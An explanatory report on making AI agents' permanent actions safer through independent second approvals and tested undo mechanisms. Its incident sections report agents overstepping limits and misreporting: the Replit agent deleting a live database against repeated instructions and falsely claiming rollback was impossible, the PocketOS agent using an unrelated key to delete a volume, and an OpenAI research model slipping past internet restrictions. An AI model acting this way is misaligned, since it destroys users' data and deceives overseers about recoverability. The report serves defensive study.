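|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 21.0 points |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 16.8 points |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 10.5 points |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, half the benefit of the second reviewer has gone, although the company still pays for all of it.

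The figures in the table are based on each reviewer working as hard in a pair as alone. If both slackened, the pair would catch less, but with independent reviewers, each one's catch rate would have to fall from 70 to about 45 per cent before the pair did no better than one careful person. Shared mistakes are therefore probably a greater danger than slackening, though the two can occur together.

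### Whether people try less hard in pairs

Psychologists use the term social loafing for the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In a group, for example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether this happens in double inspections. Participants searched 320 blurred, simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E, which they could see only by moving a sharpening tool across the image. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. No one saw a partner's marks, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

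People in teams searched for as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. A person alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and a pair found 71 per cent. Two independent inspectors with the solo success rate would have found about 64 per cent. The pairs did better because each member found slightly more than the solo inspectors did, which may have been chance. The members of a pair were strangers who searched the same images separately, and their misses were nearly independent, with a correlation below 0.1 judging by the members' own success rates. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, but these were rare (3.0 in 320 images for pairs and 1.6 for people alone).

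In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the images. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone took 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore have come from first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their marks.

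In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if the reliable partner had tired. The second inspectors found about 3 of the 9 remaining targets, roughly as many as people working alone. When Cymek added the targets found by real first inspectors, the pairs reached 67 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the blinded pairs at the same stage, so neither form was clearly better.

Pairs spent about twice as long on each image as one person did, so the experiments do not show that two people do better than one person who takes twice as long. The company could test this by comparing one engineer who has 8 minutes for a permanent change with two engineers who have 4 minutes each.

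Other studies that Cymek reviews found more loafing. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, people who did quality checks alongside two other tasks cut back the checks substantially when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when the results were hidden. In a third, pairs monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, and each person checked so much less that the pair did not check significantly more than one person alone.

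The second approver at the company would be in a similar position to the people who loafed. About 199 of every 200 permanent changes are fine, so the first approver will appear to be right nearly every time, and the second approver has other work waiting. Hiding the first approver's verdict from the second is an easy precaution against loafing.

### Checking after a machine

An approver who reviews an AI agent's proposal already comes second, after the agent. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied this position with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected and marked, though the inspection was staged. All the robot's marks were correct, but in the last quarter of the experiment it left five defects unmarked.

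Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported trying hard and feeling responsible. The researchers suspect that the students working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

The evidence is modest because it comes from only five defects and a statistical test that could detect only a decline. If the finding is right, an approver can open every record, take the full 4 minutes and feel conscientious, yet still check less well than someone who hasn't seen a machine's verdict.

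The robot and the student together still caught more defects than either did alone. The robot marked 95 per cent of all defects, while students working without it found about 80 per cent. Students working with the robot found two thirds of the defects it missed, so under 2 per cent of all defects would get past both. If these students had stayed as alert as those working alone, the figure would have been under 1 per cent.

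### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have required double checks for decades, but staff can follow the rule without checking independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, highlights an Australian study in which nurses complied with the rule more than 90 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning that the first nurse passed on information, such as the expected dose, that could influence the second. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors.

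In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check, where the policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

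The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. So a modest benefit is still possible, especially as only 231 doses went without a full check. The study included just 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so the primed ones alone must have taken about 350 hours.

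Where double checks were optional, nurses requested one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. But nurses were more likely to request a check when they were not multitasking, which might have reduced errors anyway. The difference therefore does not show that people check properly when they see a reason to.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes how checks become primed, meaning that one nurse tells another what to confirm. Over 230 hours on three English children's wards, the researchers saw very few of the independent checks that the rules demanded. Instead, one nurse said, "people show you the bottle and go, that's paracetamol, I want 3ml". The colleague then answers yes or no. Another nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process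 for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Primed checking had developed as a way to supply the two signatures the hospitals required when time and staff were short.

Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in Switzerland for *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. Ninety-two per cent thought double checks were worth the resources, but 45 per cent said two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check, and 28 per cent said checks were often superficial. Thirty per cent thought some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15 per cent admitted to doing so themselves.

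Some evidence is more encouraging. Schwappach and colleagues cite an older study in which double checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications. If each check took as long as those Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would have taken about 120 hours of checking. That might be reasonable for chemotherapy, but it is hard to justify for paracetamol. Zhao and colleagues also describe a US hospital where two people began to verify the programming of infusion pumps. Compliance rose from zero to 90 per cent, and the checks caught four errors without noticeably delaying treatment. Staff did the check during an existing pause before each procedure.

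### Why two readers of one AI summary are not independent

The two engineers could avoid priming each other and still miss the same faults. Suppose that in 75 of 100 bad proposals, the fault is visible on the approval screen, and each engineer catches 90 per cent of those. In the other 25, the agent's summary omits the decisive fact, for example by stating "no dependencies found" when the agent searched an incomplete inventory. Each engineer catches only 10 per cent of those.

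Each engineer then catches 70 of the 100, as in the earlier arithmetic. They never discuss a case or see each other's verdicts, but the pair catches 79 rather than 91 because the same summary misleads them both. In about 20 of the 21 proposals that both miss, the screen lacked the fact they needed. The correlation between their misses is 0.57. A third engineer with the same screen would raise the total only to about 82.

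In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that sharing an AI system made medical trainees' errors less alike, which complicates this account. They had 336 trainees judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer, then combined the answers into three-person committees that decided by majority. Without AI, the committees were right 70.5 per cent of the time, 5.1 percentage points below what they would have achieved if the members' errors had been independent. When all the members had the same AI system's help during the diagnosis, the committees were right 82.6 per cent of the time, and the shortfall fell to 2.3 points.

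A likely reason is that some scans fool most beginners, and the AI corrected those shared mistakes. The trainees could also see the original scans, and they overruled the AI in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong, whereas the engineers have only a summary. The averages also cover all 30 cases, including 25 where the AI was right, but a second approver is there for the cases where it is wrong. He and colleagues also found that giving AI help only during training increased the shortfall to 6.4 points. A company that trains all its approvers on the same agent's explanations might therefore find that they miss the same problems as the agent, even when they work without it.

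### How to make the second check independent

Giving the two approvers different evidence helps most. In the example of 100 bad proposals, suppose the second approver works from the storage log and the backup catalogue instead of the agent's summary, and catches 70 per cent of both kinds of fault. The pair now catches 91 of the 100 because the second approver no longer misses faults for the same reason as the first, even though neither has become more careful or skilled.

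Two reviewers with different expertise can catch even more faults. A data owner might catch 90 per cent of the hidden faults but only 63 per cent of the visible ones, or about 70 per cent overall. Together, the data owner and the engineer would catch 95 per cent. That is more than two independent reviewers with the same overall catch rate would find, because each is better at catching the faults the other tends to miss. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning supports replacing one of the company's two engineers with someone who knows the data.

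For vol-0417, the engineer would see the usual screen and decide whether the request is correct and permitted. The head of billing would receive only a question, "Does your team need anything on vol-0417?", with a link to the list of files and the log of what wrote them. They would not see the agent's recommendation or the figure of 63 idle days. The software would allow the deletion only if both answers supported it.

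Zhao and colleagues give nurses similar advice. The second nurse should start from the original order, compare it with the prepared medicine, and look at the first nurse's work only after finishing. Software can enforce the sequence by having each person enter a result separately and then flagging any difference.

The company should hide both the first approver's name and their verdict from the second approver. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses were sometimes reluctant to question a senior colleague, and a junior engineer may feel the same about a deletion that the head of infrastructure has approved. After both have answered, they should see each other's reasons, since a disagreement may reveal a fact that one of them lacked.

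Hiding the first approver's verdict from the second will probably make approvers refuse more good changes. In Cymek's second experiment, inspectors who saw their partner's marks raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone. The policy owner should also trace both approvers' evidence to its source, since an inventory that staff compiled from the agent's own 60 days of activity records would not count as separate evidence.

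### When AI replaces one of the two readers

Breast screening provides the best evidence on whether the second checker has to be a person. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive given that only a few in every thousand women screened have cancer.

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues tested whether an AI system could replace one of two radiologists in Stockholm. Two radiologists and the AI all assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The AI assessed the images themselves, not a colleague's opinion of them.

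Sweden's MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which the system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the AI's score and, for the riskier mammograms, its marks on the image. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading. It required 44 per cent fewer readings and had nearly the same rate of false alarms.

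Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that screening missed. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that dropping the second radiologist for most women did not make screening less safe.

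MASAI supports using two people where the risk is high and one elsewhere, which is how the company has divided its changes. It offers weaker support for replacing the second approver of a permanent deletion with another AI model. The screening systems were trained on large collections of images with known outcomes, and a mammogram contains most of what a reader needs. But whether someone still needs the files on vol-0417 may not be recorded anywhere a model can search.

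### The two-person rule in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a second person to check the output of one kind of system: those that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in security footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

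A wrongful arrest in Detroit in January 2020 shows why two approvers need to judge separately. A facial recognition system had matched Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to blurred footage of a shoplifter. The police then showed a security contractor a set of photographs that included Williams's, and she picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the same footage. Her identification therefore supported the match without adding any new evidence.

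The Act does not define "separately" or require that the second person not know the first person's conclusion. Its preamble suggests that automatic records of the two verifications could be enough, and that the two people may work for the same organisation. A police force could perhaps comply by having two officers look in turn at the same pair of photographs, which would be close to a primed check.

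The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most harm. The rule does not apply there if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses, the rule takes effect on 2 December 2027.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's recent outages led to a public dispute over whether the company had introduced a second approval for work done with AI. The dispute began with an incident in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the US radio station WIXX, a system for AWS customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

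Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It said it had responded to the access error by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to review access to live systems.

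The second round came in March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping website. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this requirement as already in force.

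Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to the company, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports make the denial harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing before the meeting, and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. These reports could be consistent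 with Amazon's denial, since a rule for everyone who changes a critical system doesn't single out people who use AI. It's unclear from the public record what Treadwell first intended.

In the wiki incident, a senior engineer who read the same AI advice might well have approved it too, unless they knew the wiki was out of date. Someone of any rank who checked the live system would have had a better chance of catching the mistake. Sending every AI-assisted change to a small group of senior engineers would also create the kind of queue in which reviewers' attention declines fastest.

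### When a second approver is worth it

If each review takes 4 minutes and one change in 200 is bad, a second approver spends about 13 hours reviewing for each bad change. Most of that time achieves nothing, because the first approver would have caught 70 per cent of the bad changes anyway.

| How the second approver works | Extra bad changes caught | Staff time per extra catch | Cost at €60 an hour |
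|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21 in 100 | 63 hours | €3,800 |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 10.5 in 100 | 127 hours | €7,600 |
| Mostly confirming the first | 1 in 100 | 1,333 hours | €80,000 |

A second approver is worth having if the average loss from a bad change exceeds the figure in the last column. The loss from permanent changes probably does, if the check is reasonably independent. Losing the billing records would cost €2 million, and even a handful of much smaller losses would average more than €7,600. For the 72 shared changes, a mistake causes up to an hour of disruption. If those changes are wrong equally often, a second approver would spend at least 63 hours of work to prevent each hour of disruption, which makes sense only for a system whose failure is extremely expensive.

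Requiring a second approval also leads to more needless refusals. With the best of the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, one reviewer would refuse about 282 of the company's good permanent changes a year. Two independent reviewers would refuse about 525 if either could block a change. The second reviewer would stop roughly two more bad changes a year, so the extra refusals are acceptable only where each one does little harm.

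Two approvals also take longer than one. If each approver independently answers within an hour 80 per cent of the time, both do so only 64 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in Malaysia where managers retrained staff and introduced a standard procedure for giving medicines. A year later, compliance with the second check of dose calculations had fallen from 79 to 5 per cent, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one. An employer that requires two approvers therefore has to put both on the rota.

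Urgent security fixes need an exception to the two-person rule. One engineer should be able to install such a fix alone and have a colleague review it the next day, as long as someone can undo it. The policy owner should write down which changes qualify, because otherwise people will label late changes urgent to avoid waiting for a second approval.

The effect of diffusion of responsibility is harder to estimate. About half of the Swiss nurses agreed that a double check shares responsibility, and 95 per cent found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Reassurance may help people who do frightening work every day, but it can also make them less careful. Schwappach and colleagues mention a hospital that moved from double to single checks although its nurses strongly objected. A year and a half later, the nurses welcomed the change and felt more accountable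 for the medicines they gave.

Giving the two approvers separate questions, as for vol-0417, makes each less likely to rely on the other to check. If both signed a general statement that the deletion is safe, each could assume that the other had checked billing.

Some second approvals are not worth having. If the only available approver is another engineer with the same screen and the same 4 minutes, the first engineer might achieve more by spending the extra half hour a day tracing what two of the volumes hold. Approval from the head of billing takes little time and adds knowledge that no engineer has. If the head of billing is on holiday, the deletion can wait, at a cost of €40 a month.

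## Making actions reversible

Two independent approvers who together catch 91 per cent of bad changes would still let through about one of the company's 10 bad permanent changes a year. That change could be the deletion of vol-0417, which would cost the company about €2 million if the deletion software erased the data at once. If the company could still restore the volume, the deletion would only disrupt work for a morning when the billing software next ran.

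### Stopping, undoing, repairing and compensating

Switching off an AI agent does not undo what it has already done, so an off switch alone does not make it safe. An organisation may need four different responses to a bad action and has to prepare each separately.

| Response | What it achieves | After the deletion of vol-0417 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Prevents further actions | The agent makes no more deletions |
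| Undoing | Returns the system to its earlier state | Staff restore the volume from a copy |
| Repairing | Corrects effects that the undo does not reach | Staff withdraw wrong bills and rebuild missing records from bank statements |
| Compensating | Gives people something for the harm that remains | Customers get back their late fees, with a payment for their trouble |

A system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 stops jobs that use AI models but does not undo what they have already done. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes central software that tracks the jobs on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop the job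 by withdrawing that permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that helps the system handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models.

This design is sensible because it doesn't depend on the job responding to a stop command, but it doesn't reverse any actions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after the stop, without new output from the model. A deletion the program had already ordered would presumably go ahead.

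The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop the job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Even an instant decision can come too late. In April 2026 an agent deleted the software company PocketOS's live database in 9 seconds.

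According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which prevents them from causing some irreversible effects. OpenAI therefore does not rely solely on stopping them.

When a decision has harmed a person, compensation may be the only response left. The ruling in Frances Walter's favour came more than a year late and could not undo the weeks of pain and worry.

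### Rollback methods and what they cannot recover

| Method | How it works | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The software hides the data now and erases them later | Work that stops while the data are hidden, and data lost by another route |
| Snapshots | The software copies the whole system at set times | Changes since the last copy |
| Staged release | A small share of users gets the change first, and software reverses it if errors rise | Harm to those first users |
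| Payment hold | The money waits before it leaves | Money already released, and the time an honest payee spends waiting |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first | Messages people have read, and whatever they did because of them |

None of these methods can recover disclosed data. A company can repair a password leak by replacing the password, but it can't make a stranger forget a medical record they have read.

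Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, delays the deletion of storage volumes. Abdelwahab of Railway describes a program that schedules the erasure and gives the customer 48 hours to cancel it. The delay applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, as a customer who had replaced a volume learned in the support thread *Production Data Loss* (2026). The customer in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* had erased the data inside a database but left the volume in place, so there was no deleted volume to restore.

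The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes somebody to notice a problem. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, says that may be hours or days, but for vol-0417 it is much longer, because the billing software doesn't need its records again until 1 January. If the engineer approves the deletion on 3 December, a 48-hour hold ends nearly four weeks before that date. A 30-day hold ends on 2 January, which leaves the company one day, a public holiday, to find the fault.

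A similar delay works for messages. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* by miclchen proposes a layer between agents and the services they use. An email becomes a draft, a deleted file moves to the trash, and a person reviews a batch of these actions before they take effect. Stopping an email before it is sent is about the only way to undo it.

Snapshots cover more kinds of damage, including bad edits. IT Brew (2026) describes a "rewind" feature from the security company Rubrik that uses snapshots to roll back an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and actions outside the organisation are harder to undo. Restoring a snapshot also loses any work done since it was taken. If the system makes a copy at 2 a.m. and an agent destroys the database at 11 p.m., up to 21 hours of work is gone. According to Railway's documentation,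 restoring one of its volume backups also removes any newer ones. Railway's alternative, point-in-time recovery, keeps a continuous record of changes, so staff can return to the minute before the mistake.

In a staged release, the company might give a new billing program to 1 per cent of its 18,000 customers, or 180 people. If errors rise, software switches those customers back to the old version without waiting for approval. This limits the harm from a bad change well if the fault is common and shows up quickly. If the fault affects 1 customer in 1,000, there is about a 16 per cent chance that any of the 180 will encounter it. With 1,800 customers, the chance rises to 83 per cent, but ten times as many people are exposed. Switching back can't withdraw a wrong bill that a customer has already paid, and the software may miss faults that nobody thought to measure. The first users should also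 resemble the rest, unlike the 30 sites in Atlassian's first run.

Holding a payment for a day gives staff a chance to cancel it before the money leaves the account. Citibank had no such delay when it sent Revlon's lenders nearly $900 million by mistake. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years and an appeal court ruling to recover it. However, a day's delay, which matters little to a large supplier, may leave a person on benefits unable to pay the rent.

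Compensating transactions suit work that passes through several systems, where no single snapshot covers all of them. Suppose an agent takes a customer's payment, reserves a hotel room and then fails to book the flight. The software runs the opposite steps in reverse order, releasing the room and then refunding the payment. TianPan.co (2026) stresses that such steps are not perfect inverses. The refund may arrive three days later, after the customer's bank has charged for an overdraft, and the confirmation email cannot be unsent. TianPan.co recommends that designers ask how each agent action could be corrected. Actions with no known correction need approval beforehand.

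### How often agents' damage is permanent

In April 2026 Zhong and colleagues published the most systematic evidence so far on whether people recover from the mistakes AI agents make with files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software projects' bug trackers. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

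For the 207 incidents and attacks, they classified what happened.

| Question | Findings, where the report gave an answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong (68%), recognised the harm and apologised (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
| Did the user notice? | At once (83%), later (10%), never (8%) |
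| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only partly (17%), not at all (23%) |

Forty per cent of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss. This probably overstates the share of all agents' mistakes that are permanent, because people rarely post publicly about a file they quickly restored. The figure for noticing at once probably overstates how often people notice losses immediately, since unnoticed losses go unreported.

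Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little idea of what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. The AI model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and enforces limits on them, contributed to 218. These causes overlap with each other and with the problems in user review. More careful users would have helped, but most of the reports involved safeguards that failed before or without any human decision.

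Even Git, the standard tool for keeping past versions of code, cannot always undo an agent's actions. It does not track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

### A filesystem with an undo

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes in a staging area, and only the user can make them final or alter the filesystem's rules. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try again. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

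The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent accepted the result, in one case because it mistook the deletion of a source folder for a normal part of publishing a program. The user could still reject those changes because they were in the staging area.

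On 112 ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. A company could therefore have fewer prompts and a better way to undo the agent's actions, a combination that is unusual among safeguards for approvals.

The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, small enough for the agent to spot a missing file easily. No real users took part, so the tests don't show how many would have noticed the deleted folder before accepting the changes. YoloFS covers files on the user's own computer, so it could not have held back the order to delete PocketOS's volume, which went to a cloud company.

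### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told the agent not to change anything and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the live data because the test version of the app used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised.

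The agent then falsely reported that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data manually. According to the technology publication The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature, but the agent had no access to the documentation on it. Replit has since separated test databases from live ones, made restoring simpler, and given the agent access to the documentation.

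PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent ran into a problem with a login credential during routine work on 24 April 2026. The agent decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway, and used an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the live database and its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

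The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old copy of the database left more to repair, because recent subscribers were missing from it but remained in the payment system, which kept charging them.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that Railway had told another customer about this gap after a similar loss on 13 April. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and it recovered PocketOS's database within days. It now delays every deletion by 48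 hours and delays the deletion of backups too. Crane reported the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to stop the deletion.

An undo is of little use in an emergency if only the vendor's staff know about it. In both cases the data survived, but the people who needed them did not know that. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, and the agent told Lemkin that it wasn't.

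In *Remediation*, Vanlightly doubts that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state can be trusted to fix it, since it may make things worse. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' tests reversed most of their mistakes, but the filesystem gave them an accurate list of what had changed and a safe state to return to. If an agent lacks either of these, a person should take over repairing the damage it caused.

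### What an undo is worth

Suppose a change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of $500,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such changes, is $5,000. Now suppose the company can try to undo a mistake at a cost of $2,000 per attempt. With p as the chance of a mistake, s as the chance that the undo works, L as the loss and c as the cost of trying, the expected cost is

p × [(1 − s) × L + c]

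| Undo | Calculation | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% × $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Works 95% of the time | 1% × ($25,000 + $2,000) | $270 |
| Works half the time | 1% × ($250,000 + $2,000) | $2,520 |

The cost of attempting an undo hardly matters, because the company pays it only after a mistake. Reliability matters a great deal, since raising it from 50 to 95 per cent saves $2,250 per change, more than the attempt itself costs. If the company also had to spend $2,000 on every change to keep an undo ready, the total per change would be $2,250 with the reliable undo and $4,500 with the unreliable one, which would barely be worth having.

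Companies rarely know which row of the table applies to them, because a list of backups doesn't show which ones will restore. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, learned this in February 2026, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. His coding agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file that lists them. Grigorev had changed computers without moving that file, so the agent built duplicates of systems that already existed. During the clean-up, the agent swapped in the old file, which listed the real systems, and told Terraform to destroy everything on it.

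The command removed two and a half years of students' work and every snapshot Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found one he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev admits he had never fully tested a restore.

Software now builds a new database from the backup every night and runs a simple query on it. This is a much better test than checking that a backup file exists, though counting the rows in one table would not detect that another table was empty. One successful restore is weak evidence, because a process that works only half the time would still pass one test in two. It takes 59 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a restore works at least 95 per cent of the time. Nightly tests can provide that evidence in two months, whereas annual tests would take 59 years.

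### Whether an undo makes approvers careless

An approver who believes that staff can reverse any mistake has less reason to look for one. Grigorev's account supports this objection. He says he relied too much on backups that he assumed existed, and he did not have the protection he expected from them.

The same arithmetic shows how much more careless approvers could become before the company was worse off than with careful approvers and no undo. If the undo works 95 per cent of the time, each mistake costs $27,000 on average instead of $500,000, so the chance of a mistake would have to rise from 1 per cent to about 18.5 per cent. If the undo works half the time, the chance would only have to rise to about 2 per cent. Approvers could plausibly become twice as careless, but hardly eighteen times, so the objection is strong against untested undos but weak against reliable ones.

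The case is stronger where the loss falls on somebody else. The calculation includes only the company's costs, and a successful restore may cost the company $2,000 while its customers lose a day's trade, as the car rental firms did. For such changes, the approver should see what harm would remain after the change is undone, as well as that it can be undone. For example, the screen could read "recoverable for 100 days, but customers cannot see their bills in the meantime", which is less reassuring than a green "reversible" label.

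### When small reversible steps add up

A series of steps may be irreversible even if each step was reversible when it was approved. Suppose the old archive does contain a second copy of the billing records. On 20 October the agent deletes that copy as a duplicate, with a 30-day hold, which is reasonable because vol-0417 contains the same files. On 3 December the agent proposes deleting vol-0417 as idle. The hold on the archive copy ended two weeks earlier, so the second approver is deciding whether to delete the only remaining copy, but neither request mentions the other.

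Changing a setting can also delete data permanently. Someone can cut a backup retention period from 90 days to 7 and restore it within a minute, but by then the software may have erased 83 days of backups. The policy owner should treat any change that shortens a hold, removes a copy or disables a backup as permanent, even if the setting is easy to reset.

Undoing a change also becomes harder as other work builds on it. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback discards everything done after the chosen point, including people's own edits. If staff discover on Friday that an agent corrupted some prices on Monday, restoring Monday's snapshot would erase four days of orders. For this reason, The Stack argues for tools that can undo an agent's specific actions. Until a company has them, it may have to correct the prices by hand instead of rolling back.

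A long series of changes is also less likely to be fully reversible. If an agent makes 20 changes and staff have a 95 per cent chance of undoing each one, they have about a 36 per cent chance of undoing all 20, assuming that failures are independent. The approver of a large migration should therefore ask for one tested way to restore the original state, instead of relying on staff to undo each change separately.

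### Who owns the undo, and for how long

At the company, the executor team should be responsible for reversing storage deletions, because it runs the deletion software. It should run the restore tests, keep written instructions that don't depend on the agent, and have someone on call who can start a restore at any hour without asking permission. The agent should have no access to the backups or to the setting that controls the hold, and neither should any key it might find, as Crane's experience shows. Until a restore has passed its tests, the policy owner should keep scoring the deletion as permanent.

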